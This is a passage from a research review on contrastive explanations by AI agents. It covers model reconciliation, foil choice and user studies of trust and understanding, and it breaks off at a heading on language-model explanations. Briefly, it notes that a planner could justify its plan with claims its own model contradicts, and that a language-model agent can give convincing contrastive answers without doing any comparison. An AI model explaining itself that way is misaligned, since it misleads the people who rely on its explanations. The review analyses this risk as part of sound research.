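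Finding the right corrections can be slow because the number of combinations grows quickly. In one problem about stacking blocks, the program took 18 seconds when the two models differed in three places, ten minutes when they differed in seven, and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster approximation, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan will be the best one.

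The agent also faces a more basic difficulty, which is knowing what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it did know. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), acknowledges that people's models of tasks are hard to obtain and that agents must learn them. Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the person to compare the models. The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes the two methods as opposites, because reconciliation changes the person's model to fit the planner's, while forcing the foil changes the planner's model to fit the person's request.

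Reconciliation also assumes that people are perfectly rational, so that anyone with the right facts will see that the plan is best. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) gives two reasons why people need explanations: their model differs from the agent's, and their ability to reason about it is limited. Correcting their model addresses only the first. A coordinator might know every relevant fact about the valley and still fail to see, in half a minute, why one route is better than another. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) acknowledges that people aren't necessarily perfectly rational, but refers to studies in which the explanations were still useful in many scenarios.

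Requiring the best possible plan also causes problems for the agent. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether an explanation needs the best plan, and points out that no program can find it in every case for systems that mix separate actions with continuously changing quantities. A drone that chooses between search areas while its battery drains is such a system.

An agent can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects, even if another action is better according to its own model. This is sensible when the expected action is only slightly worse. But a drone that searched the wood first just because the coordinator expected it to might lose its only chance to search the bank.

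Finally, reconciliation corrects only the mistakes that make the current plan look wrong. The coordinator who doesn't know that leaves block a thermal camera may still find the drone's route reasonable, in which case the method would not correct the mistake, even if it causes trouble later. The method is also honest only because it requires corrections to agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule, a planner could justify its plan with claims that its own model contradicts.

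### Comparing expected consequences

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually have no goal-plan tree, and often have no description of their actions that a planner could use. But many estimate the expected total reward from taking a given action in a given situation. An agent with estimates for both the fact and the foil can compare them.

The totals explain very little, since "the bank scored 4 and the wood scored 2" only restates the choice. But if the designers built the reward from separate parts, the agent can learn an estimate for each part and compare the options on each one. In an invented example, a drone gains points for finding the walker and loses points for using its battery. At the bank it expects to gain 6 points for finding the walker and lose 2 for the battery, and at the wood it expects to gain 3 and lose 1. The drone can then answer that it chose the bank because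 it is more likely to find the walker there, even though the flight will use more power.

Another approach is to show people what would happen after each action. For example, Winikoff cites work by Amitai, Septon and Amir that explains an agent's behaviour through the outcomes of actions it did not take.

The agent has to make an assumption about what it would do after the foil. If it assumes it would return to its usual policy, a drone that turned towards the wood might turn round at the next step and fly to the bank. The two futures would then be almost the same, and the comparison would understate the difference between searching the bank and searching the wood. The estimates may also be poor for actions the agent rarely tried in training, which probably include many of the foils people ask about.

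Even when the drone's estimates are accurate, the answer doesn't explain what led to them. The coordinator hears that the bank is more promising but doesn't hear about the river. Winikoff suggests that his own algorithm might extend to such agents if someone first built a graph of their observed behaviour and used it to attribute beliefs and intentions to them. The resulting reasons would be familiar to people, but they would come from an observer's description of the agent instead of from the program that made the choice.

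A language-model agent can produce answers in any of these forms without running any of these methods, so a well-formed contrastive answer from one is not evidence that a program compared the fact with the foil.

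## Which alternative the answer should address

Premise 3 is that an agent can tell which alternative a person means when they ask "why?" An agent can get a foil in four ways. The person can name it, the agent can use its own second choice, or the agent can predict what the person would have chosen. The agent can also show several alternatives and leave the person to pick out the one that matters. (Winikoff's algorithm for BDI agents avoids choosing by answering for every valid foil at once, which can make the answer as long as a full explanation.)

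### Foils that people name

A coordinator who asks "Why the bank rather than the wood?" names the foil, so the drone doesn't have to infer it. But people often leave the foil out, or say only that they expected the agent to do something it didn't. For example, Krarup and colleagues point out that when a user asks only why a warehouse robot didn't set up a particular shelf, it isn't clear what the user wants to achieve.

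Even a question with a clear foil may not reveal what puzzles the person. In an example from *Explainable Planning* (2017), two rovers have to send back data about rocks, and a user asks why the first rover carries out one of the steps. To answer, the system takes that step away from the first rover and replans. The new plan takes much longer, so the system can reply that using the first rover for this step makes the plan better.

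This is true, but in the new plan the second rover does everything, and the user may wonder why the first rover can't do some of the other work. If the system requires the planner to give the first rover at least one action, the planner can't find a useful one. If the system requires that action to achieve one of the goals, the planner finds no plan. After two rounds of questions, the user knows that the first rover has nothing else useful to do but still doesn't know why.

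### The agent's second choice

An agent that scores its options can always use the one with the second-highest score as the foil. Many programs that explain classifications similarly use the closest outcome that the model did not choose. Buçinca and colleagues object that such a foil reflects how the model represents the task and may not match how people think about it.

The search drone example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the drone's scores of 9 for the bank, 6 for the quarry and 4 for the wood are each the sum of three parts, whose values are also invented.

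| Place | Urgency | Chance of finding the walker | Cost of the flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 7 | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| Quarry | 7 | 3 | −4 | 6 |
| Wood | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 |

The drone's second choice is the quarry, which differs from the bank only in being farther away. When the coordinator asks "Why the bank?", the drone answers that the bank is closer. But the coordinator had expected it to go to the wood, where the walker is most likely to be. The wood is just as close as the bank, so the answer makes no sense to them, and they may start to suspect a fault in the drone's map. They needed to hear that the river will soon cover the bank, while the wood can be searched later.

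An agent's second choice often scores well for the same reasons as its first, so the difference between them can be minor. People are more likely to be surprised when they have weighed something differently from the agent. The coordinator, for example, was thinking about where the walker might be and had not considered how soon each place would become impossible to search.

The experiment by Besch and Gerstenberg gives another reason to doubt that the answer should address the nearest alternative. What could have happened instead predicted people's foils better than closeness did. But the experiment used people's judgments of closeness, and a program's closeness scores might match people's foils better or worse.

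### Predicting what the person would have chosen

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same 15 scenes to four language models to test whether they would infer the same foils as people. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most popular human answer in 12 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two much smaller models did so in 6 and 5. Each scene had three options, so random guessing would match the most popular answer in about five scenes. Newer models may do better, but the task was easier than a drone's would be, because the human participants were told to assume that the person asking knew everything they did. A drone and its coordinator have different information, which is often why the coordinator has to ask.

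Buçinca and colleagues took another approach, which was to learn the foil from choices that people had already made. Their system has four modules:

1. A task model chooses the AI's recommendation, which is the fact.
2. A human model predicts what people would probably choose, which is the foil.
3. A contrast module works out where the two differ.
4. A presentation module, which uses a language model, turns the differences into readable text.

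The test task, which anyone could attempt, was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates, while the human model predicts that people would choose resistance training.

The task model and the human model both score an exercise by how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit the person, but they weight these factors differently. The researchers learned the task model's weights from the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, and the human model's weights from the choices of laypeople. The foil is the exercise, other than the expert's choice, that scores highest with the laypeople's weights.

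The contrast module then compares the two exercises using the expert's weights. Let g(fact) and g(foil) be lists of how well each exercise suits Natalie on each factor, and let w be the list of expert weights. The module calculates

Δ = w ∘ g(fact) − w ∘ g(foil),

where ∘ means multiplying the two lists item by item. A positive number in Δ marks a factor on which the recommendation is better, and a negative number marks one on which the foil is better. The module drops any factor with a zero, because it doesn't distinguish the two exercises.

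In its explanation to Natalie, the AI concedes that resistance training may build more muscle, but argues that pilates will do more for her flexibility. In a *one-sided explanation*, the AI argues only for its own choice, so it also mentions that pilates is gentle enough for Natalie, builds muscle, and usually takes place indoors and in a group.

In the experiment, 628 people chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 more under one of five conditions, and finally for another five without help. One group never got help. A second received the AI's recommendation with a one-sided explanation. Two groups saw contrastive explanations before they chose, one with the predicted foil and the other with a foil picked at random. Both groups were told that the foil was what "many people" would choose. The last group chose first and then saw an explanation that used their own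 choice as the foil.

The researchers measured learning by the share of correct answers in the final five tasks, adjusted for how well people had done in the first five. The effect sizes in the table are differences from the group without AI, in standard deviations.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct answers afterwards | Effect on learning | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
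| No AI | 32% | – | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 0.30 (not significant) | 58% |
| Contrast with predicted foil | 47% | 0.65 | 58% |
| Contrast with random foil | 41% | 0.40 | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | 0.47 | 59% |

People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations, with an effect size of 0.35. This supports contrastive explanations, but it is weaker evidence that the agent has to find the right foil. Predicted foils beat random ones by only 0.26, which was marginally significant (p = 0.09). They also beat the foils people chose themselves by 0.18, but this difference was not significant.

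Accuracy during the 14 tasks was 58% with one-sided explanations, 56% with predicted foils and 57% with people's own choices. None of these differences was significant.

Random foils may have done well because every exercise on the list had some merit. Buçinca and colleagues expect a bigger gap in medicine, where a random treatment would often be useless and waste a doctor's attention. They also used one human model for everyone, even though laypeople's choices varied a lot. A model of each individual might predict better foils.

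More surprisingly, people's own choices made no better foils than predicted ones, even though they were exactly what people had in mind. One possible reason is that this group saw fewer contrasts. When someone had already chosen the same exercise as the AI, there was nothing to compare, so they received a one-sided explanation.

This group also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil before choosing. Being told repeatedly why your answer is worse than a machine's is probably discouraging. People who saw predicted or random foils felt freer to choose than those who saw one-sided explanations, but no more competent or connected to the AI. Mental demand and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the groups.

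Contrasts also did not help people catch the AI's mistakes. The AI was wrong in four of the 14 tasks, and people followed it more than half the time in those tasks, whichever explanation they saw. In the conditions with predicted foils, they had little chance to do better because both exercises they saw were wrong. The AI recommended the most likely human mistake, and the foil was the second most likely one.

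The experiment shows that an agent can choose a useful foil without asking, at least for a repeated task with plenty of earlier human choices to learn from. A rescue drone may have few such records, and each search is different. The participants also hadn't asked a question. A foil that many people would choose can teach someone about exercise even if they would have chosen differently, but a coordinator who asks why the drone isn't in the wood wants an answer about the wood.

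### When the person has no alternative in mind

Predicting a person's foil doesn't help if the person doesn't know that the agent had a choice. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher gives the children's ages, expecting a discount, and checks the agent's answer against the aquarium's website. The prices match, so the agent buys the tickets. On the day of the trip, the aquarium charges extra because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

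The teacher would never have asked "Why the residents' price rather than the visitors' price?" because they didn't know there were two prices. The researchers propose that agents show people the main alternatives after doing the work. Here, the agent would list both prices before buying anything.

They tested the idea on data analysis, where reasonable choices of method can lead to very different results. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. Each considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from positive to negative.

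Participants first gave their own estimate of the answer. For one question they then saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw either three or nine analyses, along with the choices that had led to each result. Afterwards, they gave a new estimate. The researchers calculated how much weight people had given to an extreme result as

weight = (new estimate − first estimate) / (extreme result − first estimate).

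The weight ranges from 0, if the person ignored the result, to 1, if they adopted it completely. Seeing several analyses reduced it by about 0.28, a standardised effect of −0.63, which the researchers class as very large. People's estimates also ended up closer to the middle of the nine results, but their certainty barely fell.

Participants spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing several analyses than reviewing one, and found both the task and its presentation more demanding. They also reported slightly more of the useful mental effort that goes into learning. A teacher planning a school trip could use a display like this, but it would be too slow for a coordinator who has half a minute to decide during a search.

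Nine analyses had little advantage over three. They reduced the weight that people gave to extreme results slightly more, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily have been chance. People who saw nine also reported slightly less of the useful effort. Three alternatives may therefore be enough if they cover the range of outcomes, as the lowest, middle and highest results did in this experiment. An agent can choose alternatives this way only if it has already worked out each one's outcome, which takes extra computation.

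The comparison probably overstates the benefit for a typical task, because the single analysis was always extreme. An agent that happened to choose an analysis near the middle would have misled people less. Human experts also supplied the alternatives, and an agent might leave out the choice that matters most to the user. For example, if it never considered that some of the children might live in another state, it wouldn't list the visitors' price.

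People seldom thought of alternatives without help. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific statistical model or a specific variable to add. Ten more wanted to change the model or the variables but didn't say how. This also bears on premise 1, because someone may suspect that an agent had other options but be unable to name one, and then there is no foil for the agent to infer.

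Showing people alternatives does not explain them, however. Some participants looked for the one correct analysis, others settled on the middle result, and one chose the analysis that best fitted what they already believed. Seeing alternatives gives people possible foils, but they may still need to know why the agent chose its own option over a particular alternative.

People can also review an agent's choices while it is still working. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Sidecar, a tool for the minute or so that people often spend waiting for an agent. Sidecar is a chat window beside the agent's own that reads the agent's work as it happens and shows short cards. Some cards name decisions that the user's instructions left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. Others suggest directions the user might want to explore.

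Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web applications and half made videos. Sidecar showed them 54 of the agent's decisions and 58 suggestions. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for considering alternatives they would not have thought of was 6.0 with Sidecar and 4.0 without it. Six people noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One of them saw from the cards what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted a different one, and stepped in.

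Using Sidecar was also more mentally demanding, with a median rating of 5.0, compared with 2.5 without it. Some cards covered issues that people were happy to leave to the agent. A designer who saw decisions about an algorithm said she only wanted a sign-up list, and would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and fonts. An agent that shows its decisions still has to predict which ones the person cares about, although a bad prediction does less harm when they can ignore the card.

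The study doesn't show whether the finished applications and videos were better. Participants could also chat with Sidecar about their ideas, so the cards may not have prompted all the alternatives they considered. A decision card also shows only what the agent did. The user has to supply the other half of the contrast, what the agent could have done instead, which participants in the data analysis study found hard.

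### Asking first or showing afterwards

An agent can also ask the person about an open choice before it acts. If the teacher's agent had asked whether all the children lived in the state, it would have found the right price. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) removed important details from a standard set of software repair tasks. A system that checked for missing information separately from writing the code, and could ask about it, solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent. The system also asked fewer questions about simple tasks than about complex ones.

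Other agents are worse at choosing what to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for different simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where users most often left something out, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

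Users' answers can also cause an agent to fail. In one case, an agent asked which year a task referred to, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026. The website had data only for 2024, so every attempt failed. When the agent did the same task without asking, it succeeded.

An agent could limit its questions to details it has marked as assumptions. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested this limit on an agent that sets up engineering design problems from a written brief. Without the limit, asking questions corrected all six of the agent's remaining misreadings, but the agent also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. With the limit, the agent stopped asking unnecessary questions but got three fewer results right, because it had marked the relevant details as assumptions and then not asked about them.

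Questions also affect how carefully people check the result. In an experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions, such as having the lock installed within a week.

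People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about than in other parts. For instance, someone who had said whether they wanted to install the lock themselves would be less likely to notice that the installation date was too late. Asking first can encourage overreliance even when the agent asks good questions and follows the answers.

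Showing alternatives afterwards has a similar problem if the agent marks one as the best. Some participants in the data analysis study wanted it to do so. But a researcher interviewed for *Atlas* (2026), a study of how scientists follow an agent's work, reported taking an agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it presented a set of options with reasons. The agent may have been right that often, but such a habit could undo some of the benefit of seeing the alternatives.

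The better approach depends largely on whether the person can still change the outcome. The teacher can compare two ticket prices after the agent has found them, as long as it hasn't paid. But the coordinator can't search the bank once the river has covered it, so the drone should ask beforehand if it has reason to think the coordinator might disagree. Asking about everything is impractical in either case. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) liked answering questions while an agent worked, but the researchers expected that a question about every decision, such as whether to trust a particular source, would be too much.

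All these questions concern what the agent should do. The agent could establish the foil directly by answering "Why the bank?" with "Were you expecting the wood?", but none of the experiments tested this. Asking would take a few seconds of the coordinator's half-minute, and a newcomer with no expectation could not give a useful answer.

The drone could instead answer straight away and name the foil it has assumed. If it says that the bank is closer than the quarry, the coordinator who expected the wood can see that it has answered a different question, and ask about the wood. They couldn't tell this if it said only that the bank is closer.

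## Whether contrastive answers raise trust and understanding

According to premise 4, contrastive answers improve people's understanding of an agent and make their reliance on it more appropriate. Researchers measure understanding by asking people how well they think they understand the agent or by testing whether they can predict what it will do. The two measures can give different results, since a coordinator may feel sure of how a drone chooses its route and still be wrong about where it will fly next. Most experiments also measure trust, although premise 4 can be true even if trust doesn't rise.

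### Earlier comparisons

Lim, Dey and Avrahami published one of the first large comparisons, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, in 2009. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with various automatically generated explanations, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to adequate performance but lower understanding. This was early evidence that a foil may not help, although a "why not" answer is only half of a contrast, because it can explain what ruled out the alternative without explaining what favoured the fact.

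Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, describe a program that explains a robot's route. It finds the points on a map where the choice of direction matters most and gives a reason for the robot's move at each one, such as that it leads to the shortest route. The researchers asked 100 people to rate seven versions of the explanation, including no explanation and a plain list of moves. Giving a reason for a move raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but leaving out the less important moves lowered them. The version that did both was no better understood than the plain list, contrary to the researchers' prediction, though people spent much less time on it. The contrast was only in the program's calculations, because none of the versions mentioned a route the robot had rejected.

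*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these comparisons. It tested seven styles of explanation against no explanation. The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, with a virtual agent suggesting an answer to each. One style named the agent's second most likely answer and described what would have to change for the agent to give it. The researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, but it is the closest of the seven to a contrastive one because it also names a foil. Other styles included a sentence about the most relevant detail, a flow chart, similar earlier cases and a table of probabilities.

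Participants scored the agent's explanations and suggestions on a 30-item questionnaire with a maximum of 210. The counterfactual style had the highest average, at 177, which was significantly higher than the 158 for no explanation. Among the other styles, it scored significantly higher than only the table of probabilities, which averaged 145. No style produced significantly more trust than any other, or than no explanation. Style also had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took or how often they followed the agent's advice.

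Participants who scored the explanations higher tended to trust the agent more, with a correlation of 0.56. However, the better-scoring styles did not produce more trust, so the correlation may not mean that better explanations make people trust an agent. Some people may instead rate everything about an agent generously. Trust also had little time to develop, because the researchers told participants that a different agent was advising them on each question.

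A contrast can even make an explanation slower to use. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, had people predict an agent's next move in a maze. The complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's move for every position. For the contrastive version, participants first memorised the strategy of a player called Alice, who moves up in the lower half of the maze and down in the upper half, and stays put if blocked. The tree then gave the agent's move only where it differed from Alice's, and elsewhere marked its move as the same as hers.

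The researchers varied the size of both trees. A small tree had four or five endpoints and a large one had nine or ten. People answered faster with the complete tree whenever the contrastive tree was large. They also found the task easier with the complete tree whenever the complete tree was small. A small contrastive tree and a large complete tree should have suited the contrastive version best, but neither speed nor difficulty differed significantly in that case. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the four combinations.

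Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's strategy in mind may have taken extra effort. If so, the experiment put contrasts at a disadvantage they wouldn't have in a real search, where a coordinator who asks why the drone isn't in the wood is already thinking about the wood. The trees also described what the agent would do without giving reasons. The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. Still, the experiment shows that a shorter explanation is not always easier to use, although premise 2 could lead a designer to assume that it is.

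### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full ones, using the algorithm that filters a BDI agent's reasons. He received 161 responses to an online survey. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, which asked whether they agreed with absurd statements. He excluded another 27 because their answer to a single question about trust was inconsistent with their answers to a longer trust questionnaire. The remaining 104 people were in three groups of about 35, which received contrastive explanations, full explanations or none.

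Every participant read three scenes about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone, each describing the situation and what the system did. In one pancake scene, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation is that the robot wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and does not have a mixer, while the contrastive explanation includes only the last of these reasons.

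After each scene, participants said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who had received explanations also rated the explanations' quality and level of detail, and their own understanding of the decision. At the end, all three groups saw both explanations for every scene and chose between them.

Trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the median for contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians for full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. Winikoff gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone when he compares the two styles, but reverses the figures when he compares explanations with no explanation. The contrastive median is higher for both systems either way, and both differences were significant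 (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone).

Neither style produced significantly more trust than no explanation. The medians without explanations were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which is above the medians for full explanations and slightly below those for contrastive ones. The gap between the two styles may therefore have arisen partly because full explanations reduced trust. To support the case for contrastive explanations, they would have to do better than saying nothing, and this experiment did not find that they did. (With 35 people in a group, it could easily have missed a small benefit.)

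The results for the individual scenes were mixed:

| What the system did | Which explanation people preferred | Belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took the ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
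| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Drone gave supplies to a first responder | No significant preference | No significant difference |
| Drone flew to the depot to fetch supplies | Opinion split between the two | No significant difference |

Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly between the two styles in any scene. People who read contrastive explanations felt that they understood the decision better in only one scene, the one about mixing by hand (p = 0.041). Even if there were no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result across six scenes would be about one in four. The experiment did not test what participants actually understood, so it is much better evidence about trust than about understanding.

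Winikoff suspects that full explanations reduced confidence because they were too long or complex. *Ex-Plan*, a workshop paper on another way for BDI agents to give contrastive explanations, also takes the result as a warning against wordiness. Frank Kaptein and colleagues found a similar effect in a study of a health-support system for children with diabetes, where explanations made participants less likely to follow recommendations. The researchers speculated that the explanations told participants things they already knew.

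The drone's full explanations have another defect that could have lowered trust. In both scenes where someone has asked the drone to deliver supplies, the full explanation includes the reason that the drone has a task to guide the first responder, although neither scene mentions guiding anyone. The contrastive explanations leave this reason out, so a careful reader might have trusted them more. This can't account for the results with the pancake robot, whose full explanations were repetitive but fitted the scenes.

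### Foils that did not fit

People's preferences seem to depend on whether they would have thought of the foil themselves. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the foil was flipping it by tossing it, so the contrastive explanation was that the robot had a spatula. The algorithm left out that the first side was ready, because that reason applied to both methods. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have considered tossing the pancake a likely alternative. Anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, instead of leaving it to cook, would have needed to know that the first side was ready.

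The scene with the low battery appears to have the same problem, though Winikoff does not discuss it. The drone has agreed to guide a responder but flies towards a charging station instead. Its contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging the battery because it was not at the station. Most people would surely want to know why it had left the responder, and only the full explanation mentions the reason, which is the low battery. Of the six scenes, this one produced the clearest preference for the full explanation.

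By contrast, when the robot mixes by hand, the obvious alternative is to use a mixer, and the explanation is that the robot doesn't have one. The spatula and low-battery scenes show the downside when premise 3 fails and the agent picks a foil the person did not have in mind.

Four of the six contrastive explanations did not name their foil. Participants who read that the robot used a spatula because it had one could not tell what this choice was being compared with. They saw only a shorter explanation, and all three of the pancake robot's contrastive explanations gave a single reason. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of contrast from the effect of brevity without a fourth group, whose explanations would be equally short but give reasons unrelated to a foil.

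The effect of brevity is uncertain. In an earlier survey, *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) found some evidence that explanations with only one reason are too short. People were also particularly likely to prefer explanations that included what the agent valued, such as a preference for one kind of coffee over another. None of the explanations in the later experiment included such a preference, and the contrastive ones might have been more popular if they had.

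### Working with a firefighting robot

Winikoff's participants read about systems but did not use them. In two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology, students worked with a simulated robot called Brutus to rescue people from a burning office building. Brutus makes some decisions alone, such as whether to put out a fire before moving a victim. For each decision, it calculates a "moral sensitivity" score from conditions such as the temperature and the spread of smoke. If the score is too high, it leaves the decision to its human partner, who can also take over any other decision.

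In the standard version, Brutus shows a graph of how much each condition contributed to the score. Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, also showed half of the 40 participants how the conditions would have to change for the score to fall on the other side of the limit. Wu calls this a contrastive explanation. Strictly speaking, it is counterfactual, but the difference matters little here because there are only two possible outcomes, Brutus deciding or the person deciding.

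Average trust in the robot's ability rose from 5.38 to 5.82 on a seven-point scale, while average satisfaction with its explanations fell from 3.89 to 3.59 on a five-point scale. Wu reports that the rise in trust was significant (p = 0.029) and the fall in satisfaction was not (p = 0.97). These p-values are misleading because both tests were one-sided and could detect only an increase. The trust test also appears to have paired participants across the two groups, although the groups were independent. An ordinary two-sided t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.06 for both results, so the rise in trust and the fall in satisfaction are about equally uncertain.

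Wu suggests that people may have been less satisfied because they now understood the robot's decisions and disliked them. If so, they would probably have overruled the robot more often, but they seem to have done so less. The share of its decisions that they took over fell from 6% to 1.6%, though this difference was not significant. The extra information may instead have been a burden during a rescue. It also left out what the robot would have done under the changed conditions, so people had to work that out themselves.

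The other thesis, *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024), used the same robot to test general rules. For example, Brutus might add that when nobody is involved and the temperature is close to the limit, the score is always low enough for it to decide alone. With 20 people in each group, these rules made no significant difference to trust, satisfaction or how often people overruled the robot. An experiment this small is likely to detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

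### Why preference and effect come apart

People don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. In Winikoff's scenes about the spatula and the low battery, participants preferred the full explanation. But people who had received only full explanations were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly there than people who had received no explanations.

The same split appears in tests of understanding. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, people learned about an AI system's judgments, including whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. They found counterfactual explanations (he would have been over the limit on an empty stomach) more helpful than causal ones (he was under the limit because he had eaten), but they predicted the system's decisions equally well with either kind. In a second experiment,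 where people made the decisions themselves, counterfactual explanations led to more accurate answers. When the system's decisions were wrong, people found neither kind more helpful.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested explanations that showed an image of an altered situation in which an agent trained by reinforcement learning would have acted differently. The explanations helped people recognise the strategies of different agents, but people were not satisfied with them. People's better understanding also did not help them choose the right agent for a particular task.

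These splits arise partly because studies often measure preference by showing people both explanations, but measure effect by showing each group only one. Someone who sees both can notice that one leaves out a reason, while someone who sees only the shorter one may not notice the omission. This would explain why Winikoff's participants had clear preferences in four scenes when they compared the explanations directly, but rated the quality of the two styles about equally when each group saw only one.

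*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) reports two studies in which participants had to work out what different agents valued. They saw what would have happened after another action, a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards, or both. In the first study, each of 147 people saw only one kind of explanation, so what they learned from one kind could not affect how they did with another. This design could not show which kind people preferred, so in the second study 50 people saw all three. According to Winikoff, the work found that the explanations people preferred were not necessarily the most effective.

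People may also judge an explanation by whether it answers their immediate question, whereas a test requires them to apply it to a different problem. *ACTER* (2024) tested this with 60 people who saw examples of an agent crashing. One group learned which earlier action the agent should have changed and what it should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations and had to work out how the agent could have avoided them. Knowing the better action in the first crashes did not help people diagnose or correct the new ones. Each crash followed from a long chain of events, so understanding one may not have helped much with the next.

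Finally, explanations give people something to disagree with. Someone who hears only that the drone is flying to a charging station may assume there is a good reason. If they hear four reasons, they may find one weak or irrelevant and think less of the decision, even though they now know more about it. People should think less of a decision when the reasons for it really are weak, even though this looks like a failure to the designer.

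An explanation can also give people false beliefs that feel like understanding. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) ran two experiments with 364 people in total. Those who read counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions became more likely to believe that the factors it used were real-world causes. This belief was unjustified, because most such systems learn only which things tend to occur together. Suppose a drone has learned that searchers often find lost walkers near benches, and explains that it would have searched elsewhere if there had been no bench. Its partner might conclude that lost people look for somewhere to sit, when the real reason is that benches and walkers are both usually near paths.

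### What a rise in trust can show

The systems in Winikoff's scenes always behaved correctly, so higher trust in them was justified. But the experiment could not show whether contrastive explanations help people recognise a trustworthy system or make them trust any system more. A short, confident reason might also have raised trust in a faulty drone. The drone that mistook a ball for a person, for example, could have given a reason as brief as any in the experiment.

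Participants also faced no consequences if the robot ruined a pancake. The survey measured their opinions of a system described to them, which may differ from how much they would rely on it during a search. They probably held some of those opinions before the survey, since people who trusted technology in general also tended to trust the pancake robot (correlation 0.52) and the drone (0.38).

Letting people work with an agent solves only part of this problem. Pandeva notes that Brutus was capable and consistent throughout, so participants might have trusted it regardless of its explanations. Neither thesis measured whether the robot's decisions were better than the ones people would have made, so it is unclear whether fewer interventions were an improvement.

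Winikoff cites an experiment on self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues, in which people given contrastive explanations understood the car no better than people told only why it had acted. But they were significantly better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss. This helps an engineer reconstructing a crash, but the coordinator needs to recognise the bad decision before the crash happens.

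Silva and colleagues had their agent answer five of the 14 main questions wrongly, with explanations that supported the wrong answers. No style of explanation significantly changed how often people accepted the agent's correct or incorrect advice. The contrastive explanations that Buçinca and colleagues tested later also did not help people catch the AI's mistakes, but they helped people learn.

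## Explanations written by language models, and whether they help people spot errors

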